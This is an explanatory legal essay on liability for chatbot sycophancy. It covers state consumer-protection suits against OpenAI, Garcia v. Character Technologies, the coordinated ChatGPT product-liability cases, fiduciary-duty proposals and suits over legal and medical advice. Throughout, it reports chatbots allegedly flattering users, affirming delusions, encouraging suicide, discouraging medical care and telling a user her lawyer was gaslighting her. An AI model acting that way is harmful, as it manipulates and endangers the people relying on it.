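On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the suits rely on state consumer-protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, while seeming agreeable and compassionate. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

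The states' central claim is that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that this trust made its bad advice more damaging. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* explains that Arizona challenges the chatbot's design as well as its marketing. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the approving chatbot more than the critical one, which gives the states' argument some support.

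The states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That last request, like Florida's request for an injunction, has little to do with whether OpenAI misled its customers.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and its work with outside experts. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These overall figures are a poor answer to the allegations, which mostly concern a small number of heavy or vulnerable users. OpenAI also said that it wants policies covering the whole industry,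 "not just one company". That is reasonable, because a judgment against OpenAI would not directly bind its competitors.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* predicts that OpenAI will argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people who were harmed were already in crisis. The states' cases are at an early stage, with no reported ruling on their merits. In May 2026, an Iowa court let a loosely similar case proceed, the state's consumer-fraud suit against the gaming platform Roblox.

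Even if the states win, the case could have little effect on ordinary flattery. Their most serious examples involve children, violence and suicide, so a court could rule against OpenAI over its safety claims without deciding whether praising a bad business plan is deceptive.

### Two investigations

The FTC has not sued over sycophancy, but in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm, particularly to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders are part of a study, but what the FTC learns could lead to a lawsuit. It does not appear to have published any findings yet. A similar study of social media and video services took almost four years, from the FTC's orders in December 2020 to the published results in September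 2024.

New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for a coalition of 42 states, eWeek reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena explicitly covers sycophancy, as well as how ChatGPT treats minors and older people. Unlike the December letter, it is compulsory. The records could show whether OpenAI knew that flattery kept people using ChatGPT.

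### The European comparison

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are always unfair and sets general tests for others. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic decisions. The directive also bans misleading practices and aggressive ones, such as undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to pressure them. If a practice is likely to affect mainly a foreseeably vulnerable group, courts judge it by its effect on an average member of that group.

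Since a 2019 amendment, the list has included showing search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. If the shopping agent's recommendation counts as a search result and the commission moved the creams up the ranking, a regulator would not need to prove that the woman was likely to buy differently.

The bakery owner might have a weaker claim in Europe, because the directive protects people acting outside their trade or business, and someone planning to open a bakery may not count as a consumer. But the FTC has often protected small businesses. Unless the company had sold its chatbot as politically neutral, the voter would probably have no claim under either system, because choosing a governor isn't a decision about a product.

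European law may suit the goodbye case better, because the FTC would have to show that lost evenings and guilt amount to substantial injury. The European Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service as an economic decision, so a regulator could argue that the companion's farewells are an aggressive practice even if the man never spends extra money.

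## Civil liability: negligence and defective design

When a regulator wins a penalty, most of the money usually goes to the state, so people who want compensation for their own losses normally have to sue. In the United States, private suits against chatbot companies rely mainly on negligence, which concerns how carefully the company behaved, and product liability, which concerns whether its product was dangerously defective. A claimant can win under either without proving that anyone meant to cause harm.

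### What a claimant must prove in negligence

A claimant must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

Courts readily find a duty of care where carelessness could physically injure someone. They are more cautious about purely financial loss or emotional harm, because one careless statement can cost thousands of people money and almost any conduct can upset someone.

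To decide whether a company breached its duty, American judges often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. If a $1 million test would remove a one-in-ten chance of a $20 million loss, a company that skips the test is negligent, because a tenth of $20 million is $2 million.

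A developer can hardly claim now that sycophancy is unforeseeable, but negligence law requires only reasonable care. A developer that tests for sycophancy and takes sensible steps to reduce it has a good defence even if its model still flatters some people.

### How courts identify a defective design

A product liability claimant has to show that the thing is a product, that it was defective when the company supplied it, and that the defect injured her. Some defects affect a single unit, such as a loose wire in one kettle, but a chatbot's flattery would be a design defect because the same model serves everyone. American courts use two main tests for design defects.

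Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors could draw on their own experience to apply this test to an assistant that encourages a despairing user to die. The test works less well for everyday flattery, because it protects consumers less as more of them come to expect flattery from chatbots.

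The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Courts consider how likely and serious the injuries are, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. Many states require the claimant to propose a reasonable alternative design. But in California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant need only show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

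For sycophancy, a claimant could offer Pulipaka and colleagues' prompt for candour and warmth as the alternative design. She could also point to the company's later improvements. Most American courts don't let claimants use them as proof of a defect, because this might discourage companies from improving their products, but California allows it in strict-liability cases.

An invented example shows how the risk-utility test works. An assistant has 10 million users. Each year its flattery contributes to 20 serious mental-health crises, with an average loss of $500,000. A less flattering design would prevent 12 of them, avoiding $6 million in losses. Testing and running the new design would cost $3 million a year. A million users would find it slightly colder and would each pay $1 to avoid this, which adds $1 million to the cost. The safer design would save $6 million and cost $4 million, so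 the existing design is defective under the test.

If the new design prevented only 6 crises, it would save $3 million, and the existing design would pass the test. The new design might also prevent 5,000 people from losing $2,000 each on a bad financial decision, or $10 million in all. Product-liability law generally covers injuries to people and property, so a court would probably not count these losses. The company could then lawfully keep a design that costs its users $13 million a year, even though it could replace it for $4 million.

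A missing or inadequate warning can also make a product defective if a proper warning would have prevented the injury. This claim is harder to make about flattery than about a physical hazard, because a company could cite Cheng and colleagues' finding on AI labels to argue that a warning would have made no difference. The claimant could answer that the researchers didn't test a warning about flattery.

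### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading American ruling on whether a chatbot can be a defective product is the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), in a case about a teenager. The facts below are allegations described in the order. Judge Anne Conway treated them as true, as judges must before any evidence is heard.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, was then rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked that same character what would happen if he came home to her right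 now. The character urged him to come, and he died by suicide moments later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. Courts had generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, including the contents of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a suit alleging that the app's design had distracted a driver.

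Judge Conway made the same distinction within Character.AI, allowing Garcia to bring product-liability claims over defects in the app but not over the "ideas or expressions" in it. The alleged design defects included characters with human mannerisms and the lack of age checks or any way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Conversations in the app may have harmed Sewell, but the judge reasoned that these "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

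Flattery is hard to classify as either expression or design. The phrase "bold and well thought out" expresses an idea, but a training reward that makes such praise more likely is a design choice. A claimant would therefore do best to challenge the training and use the conversation only as evidence of its effects. The company would reply that there would have been no injury without the words. Judge Conway's reasoning favours the claimant, perhaps too much, because almost anything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design.

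The judge also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Garcia argued that the company's control over the app gave it a duty like a hospital's towards a patient in its custody, but cited no authority for this. The judge relied instead on a general rule of Florida law, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. That rule could cover a general-purpose assistant as easily as a companion app.

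A developer whose model runs inside another firm's app could face the same kind of claim as Google. A company that supplies a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the company substantially takes part in building it into a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and supplied the computing services it needed, and the judge found this enough at that stage for the claim to proceed. Merely selling access to a model might not be enough. But a developer that helps a start-up adapt its model into a companion could have to pay for harm that the start-up can't afford to compensate.

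The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She allowed the other main claims, including failure to warn, to proceed, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

In January 2026, before any jury had heard the case, the defendants agreed to settle it and four others, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

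The product ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of Florida law. It doesn't bind other courts, and no appeal court has reviewed it. It still has some influence. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes it as extending the approach courts had taken to social media addiction. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks early wins like this one may give claimants false hope, though he also thinks such lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry.

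### *Raine* and the coordinated cases in San Francisco

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicide with it. He died in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. According to TechSpot, they accuse the company of supplying a defective product that gave a minor detailed suicide instructions, and of failing to warn parents.

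OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that Adam's death, if it could be attributed to any cause, resulted partly or wholly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as Futurism quotes it. OpenAI's terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the service for self-harm. The company also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management (2025) reports.

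Misuse is a strong defence only when the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Teenagers often ignore terms of service, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be in despair. ChatGPT's repeated referrals to help are better evidence for OpenAI because they bear on whether the company took reasonable care, but the jury would have to weigh them against whatever else ChatGPT told him.

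OpenAI can also argue, as Character Technologies did, that its chatbot is a service rather than a product, and California's courts don't have to follow *Garcia*. Even if OpenAI won this point, the families could still sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 cases, including *Raine*, from several California courts as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). One judge manages the documents, witnesses and preliminary arguments, but the cases can still have separate trials. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the claimant in a case about a man who killed his mother and himself.

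In their motion for coordination, the lawyers described eight of these cases. Five concern suicides, two of them by minors. The claimants in the other three say ChatGPT caused or reinforced their delusions. One is Allan Brooks, the man in Florida's complaint who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. All eight suits allege that OpenAI fostered dependence through "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", combined with other features such as ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, human mannerisms and constant availability.

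All eight cases involve GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025, the month OpenAI released an update that made the model more flattering. But Adam died about two weeks before the release, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The claimants therefore need to show that GPT-4o was defective for much longer than the update was in use. OpenAI's admission that employees had already been discussing sycophancy in the model may help them.

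At a hearing in July 2026, the claimants' lawyers said the group could soon grow from about two dozen suits to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. The family's case concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had persuaded his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

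Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents the family, filed two other suits at the same time for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who it says are recovering from psychosis. Suits by survivors may be more informative about ordinary sycophancy, because a jury could have to decide how much harm a person suffers from believing something false for several months.

Rulings so far have been preliminary, and no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT's design was defective. No trial date for the coordinated cases seems to have been reported, and Swift expects the litigation to last for years. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a parallel suit over the murder-suicide (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

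A San Francisco judge acted faster that month in the case of a woman who said ChatGPT had fed her stalker's delusions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers. Courts can therefore sometimes help people who never used the chatbot, at least when they are in danger.

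### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

A claimant has to show that she would probably have avoided the loss if the company had not been negligent or the design had not been defective. In a sycophancy case, this means comparing the chatbot with a similar but more candid one. If the candid chatbot would have left the user just as ill, the flattery did not cause the illness.

Lawyers usually split this into whether flattery can cause the illness at all and whether it did so in this person. Population studies can help with both. Suppose the illness is *R* times as common among users of the flattering chatbot as among similar people using a candid one. Without other evidence, and if the chatbot only adds cases and doesn't bring forward ones that would have happened anyway, the probability that it caused a particular user's illness is

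(R − 1) / R

This passes 50% only when *R* is greater than 2, so the chatbot would have to more than double the risk. In the earlier example of the 400 patients, *R* is about 1.33, which gives the same 25%.

Chat logs can make an individual case much stronger than the average. They may show that ChatGPT introduced a delusion, or that it talked a user out of his doubts, as it did when Brooks asked whether it was role-playing. They can also help the company, for instance by showing that the user had described the delusion before ChatGPT agreed with it.

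Suicide also makes liability harder to establish, because courts traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which broke the link between an earlier wrong and the death. Many courts now make exceptions where the death was foreseeable. Liability is even harder to establish for violence against other people. In a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

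The bakery owner's task is easier in one respect, because her assistant had the figures and she would have learned of the shortage of customers from a candid reply before she signed the lease. She would still have to persuade a court that she would have listened. Evidence that she had dropped an earlier plan after criticism would help, but she would probably lose if she had texted a friend that nothing could stop her.

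### The losses that courts seldom compensate

Even if the bakery owner proves all this, she can't recover her savings through product liability, because her loss is purely financial. Her best claim is for negligent misstatement, which American courts usually call negligent misrepresentation.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small precedent from Canada, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving man that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. But the chatbot had misstated the airline's own rules, whereas the bakery owner would have to show that the praise implied something false about her figures.

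The company would also argue that she relied on the praise unreasonably. In its terms, OpenAI has told users not to treat the AI's answers as a substitute for professional advice, and has capped its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is more. Courts don't enforce every such clause, but the cap alone might discourage a lawyer from taking the case.

Even a win might be worth little. Suppose she sells the ovens for $12,000, leaving a loss of $48,000, and the jury finds her 40% to blame for not checking the plan elsewhere. She would receive $28,800. If her lawyer took a third, she would keep $19,200, and the expert witnesses needed to explain how the model worked could easily cost more than that.

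The man in the quarrel has lost contact with his sister but has no injury or financial loss. Courts allow claims for negligently caused emotional distress only within narrow limits, often requiring physical danger, physical symptoms or serious mental illness. Claims for the loss of a relative's companionship usually require that the relative was injured or killed, and siblings often can't bring them. His sister is even less likely to succeed, because the company had no dealings with her.

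American law once compensated a similar harm through a claim called alienation of affections, which let a husband or wife sue an outsider who had turned their spouse against them. From the 1930s onwards most states abolished it, partly because people used it for blackmail and because judges could not sensibly put a monetary value on lost affection. A new claim for damaged friendships or family ties would have the same problems, and many more people could bring it.

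Courts are equally reluctant to compensate a false belief or a loss of autonomy on its own. A patient whose doctor hid a risk can usually recover damages only if the risk came true. One exception is *Rees v. Darlington Memorial Hospital* (2003), in which Britain's highest court awarded £15,000 to a disabled woman who had a healthy child after a negligently performed sterilisation, because she had lost the chance to live as she had planned. The judges chose a fixed sum instead of trying to measure the loss. A similar award might suit the voter, though he would still need a legal wrong to base it on.

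### Class actions and fixed damages

One way to address these gaps is to combine small claims in a class action. This works best when a company treated everyone the same way and a court can calculate their losses with one method. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in October 2026 over the collection of children's data. Suits over sycophancy, by contrast, depend much more on what each person asked and did.

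Lawyers could avoid some of this by suing over the price. If a company sold a $20 subscription as expert advice and the flattering version was worth only $15, every subscriber lost $5 a month, whether or not they acted on the advice. The shopping agent's customers could claim they overpaid because of the hidden commission. This approach doesn't help people who use a free chatbot, and it compensates the man in the quarrel only for his subscription, not for the damage to his relationship with his sister.

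Many companies' terms also prevent class actions. OpenAI's American terms have required users to resolve most disputes through private, individual arbitration rather than in court. The Supreme Court generally enforces such clauses.

The other reply is statutory damages, a fixed sum that a legislature sets so that claimants don't have to prove how much they lost. Illinois, for example, allows $1,000 for each negligent violation of its law on fingerprints and facial scans, and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under that law. If a legislature set a similar sum for guilt-inducing farewells, the man in the goodbye case wouldn't have to prove what his lost evenings were worth.

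Fixed damages can also be far too high. If the ten million shoppers in the earlier example could each claim $1,000, the company would owe $10 billion for $200 million of harm. In federal court, a claimant must also have suffered some concrete harm, even if the statute doesn't require it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for this error. State courts can set looser rules.

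Statutory damages don't help much when an AI system takes the user's side in a family argument, because a legislature would first have to define the violation. It can describe a system that pressures users to stay when they say goodbye, but a rule against taking their side in an argument would be very hard to write.

### How a statute can help either side

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a company's breach of a safety statute can establish that it was careless, if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. In California the breach creates a presumption of carelessness, which the company can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. The claimant still has to prove causation and loss.

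This gives criminal law an indirect role in civil cases. Four of the first eight suits rely on California's offence of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In *Garcia*, the mother relied on a Florida offence concerning simulated sexual activity online in front of children. The claimants only have to meet the civil standard of proof, but they would still struggle to show that any aid or encouragement was deliberate, for the same reasons a prosecutor would.

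No comparable offence covers the bakery or quarrel cases, so claimants in them would depend on new civil rules. If a statute required companies to test for sycophancy before each release, a company that skipped the test would struggle to deny that it was careless. It could still argue that the test would not have changed the model's answer to the user in question.

Complying with a statute is usually good evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence, because legislators often set only a minimum. Some states give compliance more weight. Florida presumes that a product is not defective if it met the government safety standards that applied to the relevant risk, and presumes the opposite if it did not. A badly written standard would therefore make it harder for claimants to win. A company that passed a weak sycophancy test would start the case with a presumption in its favour, even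 if its own research showed that its users were coming to harm.

### Who pays when insurers won't

A start-up that can't afford a large judgment may still have insurance. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted broader exclusions for almost any use of AI. Insurers worry that one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

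An ordinary business liability policy would not cover most of the five cases even without these exclusions. Such policies pay for bodily injury and property damage, and many courts don't count purely emotional harm as bodily injury. The bakery owner's lost savings would fall under professional liability insurance, if the company had any.

Insurance exclusions have mixed effects on safety. An uninsured company has more of its own money at stake, so it may be more careful, unless it has too few assets to pay a judgment. Insurers that offer cover can ask for tests of sycophancy and charge more for a companion app that pressures users to stay. That would give small firms a reason to improve their products before anyone sues.

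### Proposals for new liability rules

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A deployer could be liable in the developer's place if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop companies from using their terms to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability.

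The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury and emotional distress, so the bakery owner could bring a product claim without first overcoming the rule on financial loss. It also includes distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, which comes close to treating manipulation as an injury in itself. The shopping agent case might qualify, but the quarrel probably would not, because few people would find it highly offensive for an assistant to take its user's side.

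Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would instead give developers some protection from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish details of how the systems work. The professionals would remain responsible for their advice. None of the five cases involves a professional using a system to advise someone, so the bill would not affect them.

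### The European Union's revised directive

European Union legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still deciding. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A company can be liable even if it was not careless. It can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls, which suits chatbots that change every few months.

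The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions. A claimant like Brooks could benefit from them, because the company holds the evidence about how its model came to flatter him.

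But the directive covers only death, physical injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health", and damage to property and private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the bakery owner would have to rely on national law. The man in the quarrel couldn't claim under the directive either, though a user who developed a diagnosable illness could.

The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, which raises the same difficulty as the line between design and expression in *Garcia*. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will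 argue that a flattering answer is also just bad advice, and claimants will reply that the chatbot, unlike a newspaper column, adapted its answer to what the user hoped to hear.

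## Whether AI advisers should owe a duty of loyalty

A reader who follows bad advice in a newspaper can rarely sue the publisher. Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers owe their clients a professional duty, so a client who is flattered into a ruinous decision can sue, and in many professions a licensing body can suspend the adviser. An AI company whose chatbot gives the same advice owes its user no such duty.

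In the Washington Examiner article *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, the lawyer Bryan Rotella describes a gaming executive who wanted to avoid paying more than $250 million to a studio he had acquired. His lawyers told him his plan would lead to lawsuits. A chatbot gave him step-by-step instructions, he followed them, and a Delaware court ruled that he had breached the contract.

### What fiduciaries owe their clients

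A fiduciary is someone who agrees to act for another person and has power or knowledge that the other person has to trust. Lawyers and trustees are the standard examples. American investment advisers are fiduciaries, but many people who sell financial products are not. Doctors owe their patients similar duties, though courts in some countries don't call them fiduciaries.

The most distinctive duty of fiduciaries is loyalty. They must not let their own interests conflict with the client's, or profit from their position, unless the client gives informed consent. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), an investment adviser bought shares, recommended them in its newsletter, and sold them when the price rose. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the adviser had to disclose this practice to its clients. The government did not have to prove that the adviser meant to harm its clients or that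 anyone had lost money.

Professional advisers also owe duties of care and candour. The duty of care requires the skill of a reasonably competent professional and overlaps with ordinary negligence. On candour, the American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to give "candid advice", and under the official comment they should do so even when the client will find it unpalatable.

A lawyer who praises a hopeless claim because she hates disappointing people fails in her duties of care and candour. If she praises it because she charges by the hour, she is also disloyal. An AI company whose model flatters users as a side effect of training is more like the first lawyer, but it becomes more like the second if it keeps the flattery to sell subscriptions.

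### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe some fiduciary duties. Their users hand over personal information, can't see what happens to it, and must rely on the company's assurances, much as patients rely on a doctor. Balkin would require less of a search engine than of a doctor, because users expect less from it. The search engine could still earn money from advertising, but not win people's trust and then use what they revealed against them.

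This argument fits chatbots better than it fits the companies Balkin had in mind. Someone who tells a chatbot about a family quarrel or pastes in a business plan wants personal advice, and the answer reads like an adviser's.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that the law should require companies to act in the best interests of people who expose their data and online experiences to them. This duty covers how companies design products as well as how they handle data, so it could apply to an AI companion that makes users feel guilty when they say goodbye. It would bind a company even if all its users had clicked "I agree".

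In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If shareholders gain when users stay online, but the users would be better off leaving, the directors can't be loyal to both.

Balkin replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors who obeyed it would no more betray shareholders than they do by obeying a pollution law. The asset manager BlackRock, for example, has shareholders and also owes fiduciary duties to the clients whose money it invests. The objection is weaker still for OpenAI and Anthropic because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh other people's interests against shareholders' profits. However, only sizeable shareholders can sue over how directors do this, so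 the requirement gives users no rights.

Khan and Pozen's objection about business models is harder to answer. Doctors mostly earn their living by treating patients, so serious conflicts of interest are the exception. A company funded by advertising has a conflict in almost every interaction, and judges applying a vague duty might excuse most of these conflicts. Khan and Pozen also feared that a weak duty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model. This worry applies fully to a companion app that earns more the longer people use it, but less to an assistant sold for a flat subscription fee, because long conversations cost its owner money.

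Lawmakers have started to apply the duty of loyalty to chatbots. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, lists North Carolina's SB 624 under "Duty of Loyalty". The bill follows Richards and Hartzog closely and would bar companies from designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. The tracker shows it as introduced in 2025 but not enacted. Consumer Reports and researchers at Stanford University have begun a project, Loyal Agents, on how to build AI agents that act for the consumer.

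### Nippon Life's suit over a "gaslighting" answer

A March 2026 lawsuit shows what can happen when a chatbot contradicts a professional. According to the complaint by the insurer Nippon Life (2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the company in January 2024 and signed away any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer wrote back that she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement), and ChatGPT concluded that he was.

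She dismissed her lawyers, and ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen the case. The judge refused, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Nippon Life counts 21 further motions in that case and 44 motions and similar papers in a second one, all prepared with ChatGPT. One filing cited a court decision that does not exist. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abetting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. It wants about $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

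In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), it argued that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent, because it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice. The case was still pending when he wrote in October.

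A duty of loyalty would have protected Dela Torre, the user, and Nippon Life was her opponent, so the insurer's suit is not a claim for disloyalty. Her lawyer met that duty when he told her something she didn't want to hear and turned down work he could have charged for. A loyal assistant would have explained what the release meant and why courts rarely set one aside. But if her case had been good, loyalty would have required the assistant to help her against Nippon Life. Similarly, a duty owed to the brother in the quarrel would give his sister no claim.

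### The suits over medical advice

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, he alleges that from June 2024 GPT-4o told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and gave him a "personalized recovery plan". He alleges that it repeatedly told him symptoms such as dizziness and tenderness in the groin were not serious. He says he nearly died in July 2025 from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the advice.

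Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* adds that the chatbot coached the pastor not to go to hospital and appealed to his faith. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not designed to stand in for a healthcare provider, according to a CBS News report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026).

Two other families make similar claims. The parents of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, allege that ChatGPT suggested drugs and doses to him (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. They call this practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

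Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) uses licensing law mainly to trigger California's presumption of negligence. It relies on one California statute against practising medicine without a certificate and another against AI systems that imply a licensed human is giving the advice. But the second statute took effect only in January 2026, months after Winters fell ill.

A doctor's duty of care includes asking about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned, so a chatbot can fall short of a doctor even when it doesn't flatter the user. ArentFox Schiff cites an Oxford Internet Institute study in which chatbots diagnosed 94% of cases correctly when researchers gave them all the clinical details. People who consulted the chatbots themselves chose the right course of action less than half the time, largely because they left out symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them.

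### What licensing rules catch and miss

Rules on unlicensed practice restrict who may give certain kinds of advice. In an 1841 judgment quoted by Kalish, an Illinois court said they protect people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". These rules work well against false credentials. According to ArentFox Schiff, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as medical professionals, including one that made up a licence number.

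They are a poor tool against flattery. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* divides a conversation like Dela Torre's into four stages:

1. The system explains the law in light of the facts the user supplies.
2. It applies the law to her case and reaches a conclusion.
3. It changes that conclusion to suit what she wants.
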